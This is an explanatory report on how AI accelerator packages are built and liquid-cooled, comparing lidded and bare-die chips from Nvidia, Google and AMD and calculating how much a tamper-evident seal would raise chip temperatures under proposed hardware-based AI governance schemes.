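# Bare-Die AI Accelerators, Liquid Cooling and the Difficulty of Sealing Them Against Tampering

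## How an accelerator package is cooled and what a tamper seal has to do

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models, and data centers hold thousands of them. Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. A single Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Proposals to govern AI through its hardware would add functions to these chips, such as checking where a chip is or limiting what it can run without a license. Someone could try to evade these functions by opening and altering the chip's package, so many of the proposals include a seal, a layer or enclosure that reveals or resists interference. An obvious place for a seal is over the top of the chip, but the cooling hardware presses there too. How far cooling rules out a seal depends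 first on how the package is built.

### The package from the board up

A package is the assembly of silicon, memory and supporting layers that a manufacturer mounts on a circuit board as one part. Its lowest layer is the substrate, a laminate of organic material and copper that carries power and signals between the board and the silicon. Substrate wiring is coarse, so dies (single pieces of silicon carrying circuits) that communicate only through it get few connections, and the long links add delay and use more energy, as *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) explains. Manufacturers therefore add finer silicon wiring between the dies. In the CoWoS process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, the dies can sit on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that extends under all of them. Intel's EMIB process uses small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate only where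 dies need dense connections. A newer TSMC version, CoWoS-L, combines the two by embedding bridges in a larger interposer. TSMC has produced CoWoS-L in volume since 2024, with interposers three and a half times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

The compute dies sit on this layer, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the simplified package that *ATMPlace* (2025) models, solder bumps join the substrate to the interposer, smaller microbumps join the interposer to the dies, and epoxy fills the space around them. Vertical conductors called through-silicon vias run through the interposer and through each memory stack, which has several memory dies on top of a logic die.

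The compute dies are mounted face down in what engineers call a flip-chip package. A chipmaker builds the transistors and their wiring on one side of the silicon, then turns the die over to give the circuits a short path to the microbumps. The back of the die, which is plain silicon, faces up.

All of these layers are thin for their width. *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation for Early-Stage Design of Advanced Packages* (2026) simulates a package adapted from an NEC supercomputer processor, 60 millimeters on each side and 2.8 millimeters thick. The substrate is 0.5 to 1.0 millimeter thick, the interposer 0.1 to 0.3, and each layer of logic or memory silicon 0.015 to 0.165. In the simulation, copper expands about six and a half times as much per degree as silicon, so a package this wide and thin tends to bend as its temperature changes.

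Makers stiffen the package in response. AMD's *Lidless Flip-Chip Packages* (2025), a data-sheet page for a line of radiation-tolerant programmable chips, shows a stiffener ring around the edge of the substrate that keeps the package flat and guides the heatsink into place. The heatsink needs a raised island that fits inside the ring. The space around the die can hold capacitors only slightly shorter than the die, and AMD warns against letting conductive material touch them. A conductive film laid over the die as a seal would need the same clearances.

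Other packages have a lid, a metal plate over the dies that is also called an integrated heat spreader. Accelerator makers ship both lidded and bare-die packages, and the difference greatly affects where a seal could go.

### Two routes for the heat

Most of the heat leaves through the top of the package. The *Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap* (2023), a technology forecast from the IEEE Electronics Packaging Society, describes the traditional route, in which heat conducts from the transistors through the silicon to a heatsink or cold plate attached to the back of the chip. A heatsink transfers the heat to moving air. A cold plate is a metal block clamped onto the package, with internal channels that carry liquid coolant.

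Two solid surfaces pressed together touch at only a few points, and the air between them conducts heat poorly. Assemblers fill these gaps with a thermal interface material (TIM), which may be a paste, pad, phase-change film or metal. Under the naming convention in an IEEE EPS article on TIMs, TIM1 touches the die and TIM2 sits between the lid and the heatsink. In a liquid-cooled package with a lid, heat therefore passes through the die, TIM1, the lid, TIM2 and the base of the cold plate before it reaches the coolant.

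Each layer adds thermal resistance, the temperature rise for every watt that passes through. Bizo (2025), in *Integrated cold plates will help realize free cooling*, an analysis for the data center advisory body Uptime Institute, puts a modern cold plate at around 0.02°C per watt, so to carry 500 watts the base of the plate must be about 10°C hotter than the coolant. TIM1, the lid and TIM2 add further resistance, which Bizo treats as fixed, so a better cold plate does not reduce it. Because of the resistance of the whole stack, GPU racks typically already have a 40°C limit on incoming coolant.

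In a bare-die package, heat crosses only the silicon, one interface and the base of the cold plate. Engineers call this interface TIM1.5. Dr. Ron's *Metal TIMs 101*, a tutorial from the materials supplier Indium, explains that whoever assembles the system applies TIM1.5, because the chip is already on its circuit board by then. The chipmaker closes the top of a lidded package before it leaves the packaging line, but the top of a bare-die package stays open until a server builder mounts the cold plate. A seal between the die and the cold plate therefore has to be added during that step or survive it.

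Bizo estimates that taking the lid off a processor made with one ("delidding") and mounting the cold plate almost directly on the silicon can allow coolant 5 to 10°C warmer, but cautions that no single number covers all cases. This is an analyst's general range and does not cover any particular seal, but it gives a first sense of how much the extra layers matter. Cooling engineers consider removing one metal plate and one layer of TIM worth the risk of damaging silicon that can cost several thousand dollars, and a seal on the chip face would add a layer back.

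The die also produces heat unevenly. Bizo notes that arithmetic units produce far more heat per square millimeter than memory caches on the same die, and that the gap grows as circuits shrink. An added layer therefore raises the temperature most where the die is already hottest. Heat from the lowest die in a memory stack has to pass through every die above it, including the wiring and joints, before it reaches the cold plate, which is why IEEE's roadmap singles out HBM as hard to cool. A seal covering the whole top of the package would lengthen that path too.

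### Why anyone would seal an accelerator

Software and legal agreements can restrict how people use AI chips, but both work poorly against an owner determined to evade them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made an early case for building some of the rules into the hardware. It describes two main functions. "Verification" lets a chip's user make claims that another party can check, such as how much computation went into training a model. An "operating license" lets the chip work only while it holds a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature.

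The US Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, in order to prevent smuggling to China. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense authorization, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes it and has called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition of a "chip security mechanism" from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The definition covers physical mechanisms as well as software, firmware and hardware ones, and leaves the choice among them to the Commerce Department. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a second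 tier in the bill, under which the government would look into further measures such as anti-tamper features and could make them mandatory within two years if it found them appropriate. Regulators could therefore require a seal under the bill, but these provisions do not oblige them to.

Chip security has mostly protected a user's secrets from other people, but when the purpose is to check that the user follows a rule, "the users themselves could be attackers" (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). They own the hardware and can take it to a laboratory with nobody watching. If a chip signs its usage reports with a private key stored inside it, an owner who copies that key can sign false reports that the recipient can't tell from real ones. Both the key and the circuits that enforce the rule therefore have to be protected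 from an owner who has a reason to attack them.

Existing products do not meet this standard. Some accelerators contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides its contents from the rest of the computer and can prove to an outsider what code it is running. Bellemare (2024) states in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that the environments then in use were not secure against physical attack. CNAS found that commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware, and named tamper protection as the main technical challenge. It estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

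A company that has spent heavily on training a model also has its own reason to seal its accelerators, which is to keep thieves from copying the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for guarding such models, calls for accelerators that protect the weights even when someone physically attacks the hardware. An owner with this motive can be expected to look after the seal and report problems with it, but governance schemes cannot count on owners to do so.

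### Degrees of protection

Writers in this field use terms for tamper protection loosely, and O'Gara and colleagues try to define them. A tamper-resistant device makes interference too expensive for some relevant attackers, but not all. A tamper-evident device does not stop an attack, but it lets an inspector detect one afterwards quickly and cheaply. A tamper-responsive device (they write "tamper-respondent") detects interference and reacts, for instance by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker can defeat with the skills and money available, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee it perfectly.

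Which of these is enough depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues take over three contexts from CNAS, in order of growing hostility:

- In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

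Tamper evidence deters attackers who fear discovery. It also requires someone to inspect the device, and CNAS recommended it as a feasible next step for cases where occasional physical inspections are possible. It does little against an attacker who does not try to hide the tampering, so in that case the device has to respond by itself.

Ansari nonetheless argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with nuclear material. For Petrie and Aarne, the standard depends on what the developer promises. If a developer only needs to show what its chips did in the past, tamper evidence is enough, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the developer promises how the chips will behave in future, the enclosure must be able to disable the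 accelerator permanently before an attacker gets around the rules. This distinction seems more useful than a single standard, because a treaty might include both kinds of promise. Petrie and Aarne also expect that a tamper-evident enclosure could do without a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, and a seal with fewer parts should be easier to fit around a hot chip.

Their own proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees or flexHEG, has two components. A Guarantee Processor monitors how the accelerator is used and checks that this follows agreed rules, which the appropriate parties can update together. A Secure Enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from physical interference. In the version they develop furthest, all data and instructions entering the accelerator first pass through a flexHEG component. ARIA, the British research funding agency, commissioned the work. In a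 companion volume, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) find the most distinctive advantages in international governance, where rival states may have no inspector they would all trust to look closely at their AI programs. Ansari places flexHEG among the mechanisms that still require research and development, meaning those that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

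### Where cooling and sealing collide

The circuits face down, so heat leaves through the back of the silicon, and an attacker's instruments can also reach the circuits from that side. If a seal leaves this surface open for the cold plate, an attacker can get to it by unbolting the plate, but if the seal covers the surface, the heat has to pass through the seal. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a chip with its own seal may need a larger enclosure around it to keep tools from reaching the chip surface.

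*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey by Anka Reuel and colleagues, contains an early statement of the problem. It says that a tamper-proof enclosure must let out heat, because accelerators have demanding cooling requirements, and must also let through the high-bandwidth connections between chips. The survey cites a 2018 paper by Johannes Obermaier and Vincent Immler for this, so specialists in secure enclosures knew about the difficulty before anyone applied it to AI governance. The survey also lists affordability and scale as unsolved problems.

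Immler co-wrote a report with O'Gara and colleagues that grew out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. They trace the difficulty to the history of the field. Much of the research on protecting hardware concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power, whereas AI hardware draws hundreds of watts and combines several dies in one package. They write that an enclosure for it must "dissipate heat without weakening the security boundary", and that existing protections have not been extensively tested on high-performance chips of this type. Both documents are research agendas, so they show that informed people expect cooling to be an obstacle, but not how large the obstacle is.

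Petrie and Aarne turn the expectation into a requirement. Compatibility with cooling is goal 16 of their 25 design goals for flexHEG, which also include resistance to invasive attacks, a fit with standard racks, low cost and readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027. Ideally the system should work with both air and liquid cooling "without significantly increasing the thermal resistance", whether the seal lies between the chip and the cold plate or encloses them both. Goal 16 sets no numerical limit, such as an allowed rise in chip temperature or an allowed drop in coolant temperature. Petrie and Aarne do offer a rough guess at what would count as a significant burden on developers in general: a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical scenarios, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent with high-level political support.

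## Which accelerators ship with a lid and which without

Data centers run both lidded and bare-die accelerators. The public record is clearest for Google and Nvidia. Google removed the lid between two generations of its chips, while Nvidia added one to the successor of its bare-die H100. Several other products are hard to classify because their makers publish power ratings and memory sizes more readily than mechanical details.

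### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and announced the first liquid-cooled generation, the TPUv3, in 2018. Google engineers Padilla and Iyengar (2025) state in *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling*, a tutorial at the Hot Chips conference, that the TPUv3 had a lidded package and that the TPUv4, which Google announced in 2020, had a bare die. The TPUv4's cold plate has a pedestal, a raised block that reaches down to touch the silicon. They say this design improves heat transfer from the chip to the cold plate.

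Google changed the coolant path at the same time. In the TPUv3, the coolant passed through one cold plate after another, so engineers had to design for the last chip in the line, which received the warmest liquid. The TPUv4's cold plates are connected in parallel, with a valve that controls the flow. Padilla and Iyengar do not separate the benefit of the bare die from that of the new plumbing. They give no wattage for either chip, but they report that the TPUv3's rated power was 1.6 times that of the air-cooled TPUv2. They do show that Google was willing to use bare dies at large scale. Its liquid-cooled equipment passed 1 gigawatt by the end of 2024, although this total covers several generations.

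There is less evidence about lids on later TPUs. Makhija (2025), in *TPU Rack Overview*, a Google presentation from the same conference, describes the water-cooled rack for the newer Ironwood TPU without mentioning a lid. Google's reason for baring the die has presumably grown stronger as power has risen, which suggests a bare die, but Nvidia's history shows that this inference is unreliable. The packaging may also change again. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, a conference review from the research firm SemiAnalysis, expect Google's TPU v9 to use a new version of Intel's bridge-based packaging.

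### Nvidia's move to a lid

The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, draws up to 700 watts, and photographs of it show bare silicon. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports that a chip enthusiast known as Locuza used one of these photographs to measure the die, which a lid would have hidden, and got 822.88 square millimeters. Nvidia's own figure is 814, which leaves out the strips between dies on the wafer. ServeTheHome, whose reporter handled an H100 package at Nvidia's headquarters in April 2022, describes a central die surrounded by five working memory stacks and a sixth piece included for manufacturing yield and structural support. HotHardware also gives the die area of the older A100 as 828 square millimeters, but that doesn't show whether the package has a lid.

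According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, Nvidia added a heat spreader lid to the B200 and B300 packages in its next generation, Blackwell, whose chips draw between 1,000 and 1,400 watts. The teardown firm TechInsights took a B200 out of a Supermicro server. Its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes two dies, each nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, beside eight memory stacks. The B200 was the first Nvidia package to join its dies with silicon bridges. The public summary of the teardown does not mention the lid, so the evidence for it here comes only from SemiAnalysis.

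The dimensions may explain how Nvidia could use a lid on the B300 at twice the H100's power. The 1,400-watt B300 has two large dies where the 700-watt H100 has one, so each square millimeter of silicon has to shed roughly the same heat (assuming that memory takes a similar share of the power in both). The second die also gave Nvidia a new reason to want a lid, because the joint between the dies could crack. This is an inference from the published figures, and Nvidia has not given this explanation itself.

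Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, lacks that thermal slack. It keeps two large dies but can draw up to 2,300 watts. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia offers that maximum as one default setting and 1,800 watts as a more efficient one, and operators can choose any lower limit in software. Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* gives a maximum of 2,400 watts.

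In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Parker (2026) states that liquid cools every chip and networking component in the Rubin generation, with no fans, and that the coolant can enter at up to 45°C. The evidence for Rubin's lid comes from analysts and the trade press. Chu and colleagues describe a two-piece lid with an added stiffener to keep the package flat. Tom's Hardware also treats the standard package as lidded and compares it with a version with the lid removed.

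Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin's cooling stack uses graphene between the die and the lid, as well as liquid indium metal with gold-plated contact surfaces. Chu and colleagues place the liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate, and explain that Nvidia plates the surfaces on both sides of it with gold because the metal would otherwise corrode them. On these accounts, the two materials are in separate layers, with graphene as TIM1 and liquid indium as TIM2.

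Nvidia may have changed this design since. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors* relays claims that an "indium-graphite" interface proved unstable and that Nvidia will use ordinary graphite at both power levels. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Fully Switch to Graphene Thermal Pads*, a blog post by the materials supplier Semicorex, describes a similar switch for the standard Rubin, with liquid metal kept for the more powerful Rubin Ultra. The post pairs the graphene pads with the cooling plate, which suggests that the change affects TIM2. Neither source is strong, and the material above the lid in production units remains uncertain.

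Mujtaba also reports that the two-piece lid bent too much once Nvidia began high-volume production, and that Nvidia delayed the chip to switch to a one-piece lid. Rubin would have a lid either way. If the rumor is right, changing one metal part above the dies delayed a flagship product, and a seal in the same place would have to pass the same flatness tests.

### AMD's accelerators

AMD's MI300 family combines many small dies, called chiplets, in one package. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* lists the MI300X package as 76.8 by 72.0 millimeters and 4.9 millimeters thick. The analysis describes up to eight compute chiplets stacked on four input-output dies, with eight memory stacks alongside. The package is thick enough to include a lid, but that does not prove it has one.

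The MI300A, which combines a conventional processor with the accelerator, fits the same socket as AMD's server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD unveils Instinct MI300X GPU and MI300A APU*. Its default rating is 350 watts, which server builders can raise to 760. A socketed chip must be pressed firmly against its contacts from above, which would favor a lid, but this is also only indirect evidence. Wccftech lists the later MI350 series at 1,400 watts, as much as the hottest Blackwell chips. Power is not a reliable sign of the package type either, since Nvidia's hottest chips have lids and its cooler H100 does not.

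| Accelerator | Top of package | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv3 | Lid | 1.6 times TPUv2 | Padilla and Iyengar |
| Google TPUv4 | Bare die | Not established | Padilla and Iyengar |
| Google Ironwood | Not established | Not established | Makhija |
| Nvidia A100 | Not established | Not established | HotHardware |
| Nvidia H100 | Bare die | Up to 700 W | HotHardware, ServeTheHome |
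| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Lid | 1,000–1,400 W | Chu and colleagues |
| Nvidia Rubin | Lid | 1,800 or 2,300 W | Chu and colleagues |
| AMD MI300X | Not established | Not established | TechInsights |
| AMD MI300A | Not established | 350–760 W | Tom's Hardware |
| AMD MI350 series | Not established | Up to 1,400 W | Wccftech |

### What a lid buys

A lid reduces hot spots by spreading heat sideways before it reaches the cold plate, but much of its value is mechanical. Chu and colleagues note that it supports the package and keeps it from warping. Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks* reports that a large TSMC test package with four processor dies warped by 160 to 190 micrometers. The thinnest graphene pad Semicorex describes is about 100 micrometers thick. Clamping will flatten the package somewhat, but a pad, or a sealing film in the same gap, may still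 have to accommodate surfaces that move by more than its own thickness.

Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* reports that building a complex lid, or heat spreader, from several simpler parts can reduce warping by up to 30 percent and voids in the thermal interface by 25 percent. Nvidia, by contrast, is rumored to have had to abandon a two-piece lid because of warping. The packages and assembly methods differ, so the contrast mainly suggests that engineers have to work out the mechanics again for each large package.

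Without a lid, the cold plate presses directly on brittle silicon. Tom's Hardware reports that some Hopper GPUs cracked under certain liquid coolers, but it does not give the number of failures, name the coolers or explain how they were mounted, so the report does not show how common the problem is. It also reports that removing the lid from Rubin makes the bridges between its two compute dies considerably more vulnerable to cracking. A cracked bridge could disconnect two dies that both still work.

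It is also harder to press evenly on several exposed dies than on one. If one die sits slightly lower than its neighbor, the gap between it and the cold plate is thicker, so it runs hotter, and the higher die bears more of the force. A lid gives the cold plate a single surface to press against, but the fit still needs care. Racks for Rubin Ultra hold the circuit boards on edge, which makes it harder to keep a heavy cold plate in full contact with the heat spreader, according to Tom's Hardware.

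Other parts of the module also handle mechanical loads. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.5* (2022), an industry standard for accelerator modules, has separate sections on stiffeners above and below the circuit board, "die springs" and the long screws that attach the heatsink. A bare-die product can be reliable if its maker controls the clamping force well, and Google's experience with the TPUv4 supports this. A seal that changed the height or stiffness of the stack would disturb the clamping force, even if it conducted heat perfectly.

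### What a lid costs

Ahmad and colleagues report TSMC's tests of how a lid affects cooling in a large package, with heaters in place of working processors. With water entering at 40°C and flowing at 1 to 2 liters per minute, the package could shed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts with a lid and 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts without one, about 30 percent more. Beyond 4 liters per minute, extra flow stopped helping either version because the thermal interface material had become the limiting factor. A seal would add resistance in the same part of the stack, so an operator could not make up for it by pumping harder.

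Rubin's maximum of 2,300 watts is at the top of TSMC's lidded range. That may be a coincidence, since the test package has a different layout from Rubin's, but it fits with Nvidia's work on the layers above the die. Besides the liquid metal and the gold plating, Chu and colleagues describe a cold plate whose internal channels are 100 micrometers apart, compared with 150 before. Finer channels give the coolant more metal surface to draw heat from. Nvidia has kept the lid and compensated with more elaborate cooling. Some operators are reportedly tempted to take the lid off, for a gain that the cooling company Frore Systems models at up to 20°C.

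### Where designs are heading

Nvidia's upcoming Rubin Ultra could draw around 3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware. One way to cool such a chip is with a microchannel lid, which carries coolant through fine internal channels. The lid also serves as the cold plate, which eliminates the interface between the two. Topology Research Institute's *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Ignite the Cooling Revolution 3.0* (2025) presents microchannel lids as a response to conventional liquid cooling nearing its physical limit.

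Press reports are easy to misread because they use similar names for different parts. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Might Switch Up Cooling Solutions With Next-Gen Rubin Ultra* (2025) calls the part a "microchannel cover plate", or MCCP. Chu and colleagues use MCCP for the standard Rubin's finer cold plate, which sits on top of an ordinary lid. Only a lid with coolant running through it would change where a seal could go.

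Citing a social media leak, Wccftech reported that Nvidia first wanted the cover plates for Rubin but left its suppliers too little time, and then asked the Taiwanese manufacturer Asia Vital Components to design them for Rubin Ultra. A year later, the choice still appeared open. In *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling*, published by the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES on October 29, Lee (2026) compared 0.1-millimeter microchannels with vapor chambers, flat sealed cavities that spread heat by evaporating and condensing a liquid.

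The chip under the lid has also been changing. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relays a report that Nvidia cut the number of compute dies in Rubin Ultra from four to two because of manufacturing concerns. Mujtaba's sources blame low yields and warping. If they are right, mechanical limits constrained the package's size even without the added requirement of a seal.

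A second reported design, chip-on-wafer-on-platform (CoWoP), leaves out the substrate of the usual CoWoS package and mounts the interposer directly on the circuit board. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explores CoWoP*, which draws on DIGITIMES, this design needs no package lid, so the cooler touches the silicon. It is also expected to cost less and carry cleaner electrical signals, since the path from chip to board is shorter.

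TweakTown describes a plan for CoWoP that starts with dummy chips on a 110-by-110-millimeter test unit and moves on to working Blackwell silicon, with a Rubin version ready for production in late 2026 and available in 2027. Nvidia would keep using CoWoS alongside CoWoP. This is a supply-chain report, not an Nvidia announcement, and the switch would require more complex circuit boards and a new supply chain. For sealing, losing the substrate might matter as much as losing the lid. An enclosure around a conventional package can close against the substrate, but with CoWoP it would have to close against the main circuit board, which also carries power and signals to other parts.

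Researchers have gone further and brought coolant into contact with the silicon. In the TSMC tests that Ahmad and colleagues describe, a third version of the package had tiny silicon pillars on the backs of the dies. Water flowing between them at 8 liters per minute removed 5.3 kilowatts of heat. Microsoft etched channels into the silicon of a working Nvidia GH200 and reduced the thermal resistance between the GPU's transistors and the incoming coolant by 51 to 60 percent. The reduction for the memory stacks was only 27 to 37 percent, because a cold plate still cooled them through an interface material.

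These designs leave no dry surface above the die for a sealing film, but they require a watertight chamber over it. TSMC had to develop new sealants to hold the coolant in as the package warped and expanded, and the test package passed a helium leak test. The chamber shows that packaging engineers can close off the top of a multi-kilowatt chip when cooling requires it, though it is not built to detect tampering.

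### Sealing two kinds of package

A sealing scheme that covered only one kind of package would miss a large part of the hardware already in use. The B200 and Rubin have lids, so the chipmaker could build the protection under the lid or into the joint around its edge. On an H100 or a TPUv4, whoever mounts the cold plate would have to fit the protection against bare silicon. Petrie and Aarne specify that a seal beneath the cooler must be "very thin and very thermally conductive". The same seal would be exposed to different surfaces and pressures on lidded and bare-die packages, so a successful test on one would not automatically apply to the other.

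Sealing a chip and its cooler together depends less on the lid than on how the maker assembles the module. Chu and colleagues report that in Rubin's main rack system, one cold-plate assembly covers a whole board with two GPUs, a CPU, memory modules and power components. Assemblers now attach it right after the board is populated, whereas they used to wait until they put the parts into the chassis. An enclosure around the whole board would protect several chips at once, and the manufacturer could close it before the board reached the server builder. However, repairing any one part would mean breaking the seal on all of them.

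Rubin's lid also shows that a very hot die can be cooled with something between it and its cold plate, contrary to the simplest version of the cooling objection. Up to 2,300 watts passes through a metal plate and two interfaces. The lid may already use up most of the thermal margin, but operators can regain some by running the chip at lower power. Chu and colleagues note that several large cloud companies and AI labs run their GPUs below maximum power to get more computation per watt, and that going from 1,800 to 2,300 watts adds 20 percent to a Rubin rack's power draw for a much smaller gain in performance. An owner could therefore offset part of a seal's effect on cooling by giving up the power that adds the least performance. How much power that would take depends on the seal's thermal resistance, which is not in any product specification because these products were not designed to carry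 a seal.

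## Calculating what an extra layer over the chip costs in temperature

A seal's thickness, material and number of joints are enough to estimate how much hotter it would make a chip. The estimate uses two formulas, one for the whole path from the transistors to the coolant and one for a single layer. Nvidia's Rubin is a good example because it is among the hottest accelerators and its power and coolant temperature are public.

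### The budget for the whole path

Heat flows to the coolant only if the transistors are hotter than it, and the difference grows in proportion to the power. Tom's Hardware gives the formula that the cold plate maker Frore Systems applies to Rubin:

junction temperature = coolant inlet temperature + power × total thermal resistance

The junction temperature is the temperature of the working transistors. The total thermal resistance, measured in kelvins per watt (K/W), covers everything between the transistors and the incoming coolant. A difference of one kelvin equals a difference of one degree Celsius.

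Chipmakers cap the junction temperature. Nvidia does not always publish its caps, so Frore assumes 95°C for Rubin. If coolant enters at 45°C, the warmest that Nvidia allows, that leaves room for a 50 K rise. At 2,400 watts, the higher of the two published maximums, the whole path can have a resistance of at most 50 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.021 K/W. A cap of 105°C, which Wccftech's *Frore Systems Demos Liquidjet Coldplate With Up To 1950W TDP Cooling* gives for another chip in Frore's demonstrations, would allow a 60 K rise.

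Some of the 50 K goes into warming the coolant. Parker writes that coolant entering at 45°C leaves at roughly 55°C, so only about 40 K is available at the part of the chip nearest the outlet. This agrees with the flow rates Bizo describes as the industry's reference points, 1.2 to 1.5 liters per minute per kilowatt. At the higher rate, Nvidia's mixture of three parts water to one part propylene glycol warms by about 10 K. Faster pumping would recover a few degrees but use more energy.

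The existing layers seem to use up the rest. In Frore's Rubin demonstration, which Wccftech reports at 1,950 watts, the hottest junction reached 80.5°C with coolant entering at around 40°C. That is 0.021 K/W, the same as the budget, so at 2,400 watts with 45°C coolant the chip would reach almost exactly 95°C on the same hardware. This is a single operating point from a vendor, but it suggests that a Rubin at full power on the warmest coolant has little room for an extra layer.

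Bizo's typical figure for a cold plate, 0.02 K/W, supports the same conclusion, because the plate alone would take up 48 of the 50 K. Rubin's plate must have a lower thermal resistance than that. Its larger size makes this easier by giving the heat more surface to pass through.

### What one layer adds

For a flat layer with heat flowing straight through it, the formula is:

temperature rise = heat flux × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity

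Heat flux is the power crossing each unit of area. Thermal conductivity measures how readily a material carries heat, in watts per meter-kelvin (W/m·K). Each new joint adds its own thermal resistance, which engineers quote for one square centimeter (cm²·K/W) and multiply by the heat flux to get the temperature difference across the joint.

Suppose that Rubin has 16 cm² of compute silicon, about the area of two H100 dies, and produces its 2,400 watts of heat evenly across it. The flux is then 2,400 ÷ 16, or 150 watts per square centimeter. Climate Control News' *Next level liquid cooling* (2026) lists the previous generation's Blackwell Ultra at 1,488 square millimeters, which would raise the flux to about 160. But the memory stacks produce some of the 2,400 watts, which lowers the flux from the compute dies, so 150 is a reasonable middle value.

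A common way to detect intrusion is a tamper-sensing mesh, a pattern of fine conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or moves it. The obvious base is polyimide, the heat-resistant plastic in flexible circuits. DuPont lists the thermal conductivity of its standard polyimide film, Kapton HN, as 0.12 W/m·K. At a heat flux of 150 watts per square centimeter, or 1.5 million watts per square meter, a film 25 micrometers thick adds 1,500,000 × 0.000025 ÷ 0.12, or about 310 K, to the chip's temperature, and the chip would fail long before it got that hot.

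Manufacturers can raise the conductivity by mixing a filler into the plastic. DuPont's *Thermal conductivity properties ideal for controlling and managing heat in electronic assemblies* gives 0.46 W/m·K for the MT grade. DuPont's *Kapton® MT+* gives 0.8 W/m·K for a newer grade, which it describes as the highest of any polyimide film on the market. The newer film would still add 47 K, nearly the whole temperature budget.

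Silicon has a thermal conductivity of about 120 W/m·K at the temperatures inside a working chip, 1,000 times that of plain polyimide, so a silicon sheet twice as thick as the film adds only 0.6 K.

The table compares these layers. The last column gives the power at which the chip would reach 95°C with 45°C coolant, assuming that it reaches 95°C at 2,400 watts without an added layer.

| Addition over the compute dies | Conductivity or resistance | Temperature rise at 150 W/cm² | Power that keeps the chip at 95°C |
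|---|---|---|---|
| 25 µm plain polyimide | 0.12 W/m·K | 310 K | 330 W |
| 25 µm filled polyimide (MT) | 0.46 W/m·K | 82 K | 910 W |
| 25 µm filled polyimide (MT+) | 0.8 W/m·K | 47 K | 1,240 W |
| 50 µm silicon | 120 W/m·K | 0.6 K | 2,370 W |
| One extra interface | 0.05 cm²·K/W | 7.5 K | 2,090 W |

Published conductivities for plastic films vary with the test method. AG's *Kapton HN Insulation Film* (2021), a distributor's data sheet for the standard grade, gives a value in older units that converts to 0.20 W/m·K. DuPont's claim that MT+ conducts over three times as well as HN also fits 0.20 better than 0.12. At 0.20 W/m·K, plain film would add nearly 190 K, which is still unworkable.

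If a layer were allowed to add 5 K, it could be at most 0.4 micrometers thick in plain polyimide, 2.7 in the best filled grade and 400 in silicon. A designer could therefore put a fairly sturdy silicon plate over the chip, but hardly any plastic.

A silicon sensor would also need some insulation to keep its wires from shorting together. Silicon dioxide, the usual insulator on chips, conducts about 1.4 W/m·K, so each micrometer of it across the whole surface adds about 1 K. That is tolerable for a sensor with one or two thin layers of wiring, but much less so for one with ten. Copper columns running through the film could also give a plastic mesh a better heat path. If copper filled 5 percent of the area, the film would add only about 2 K in the ideal case, but the columns would take space from the sensing wires and the film would still need its joints.

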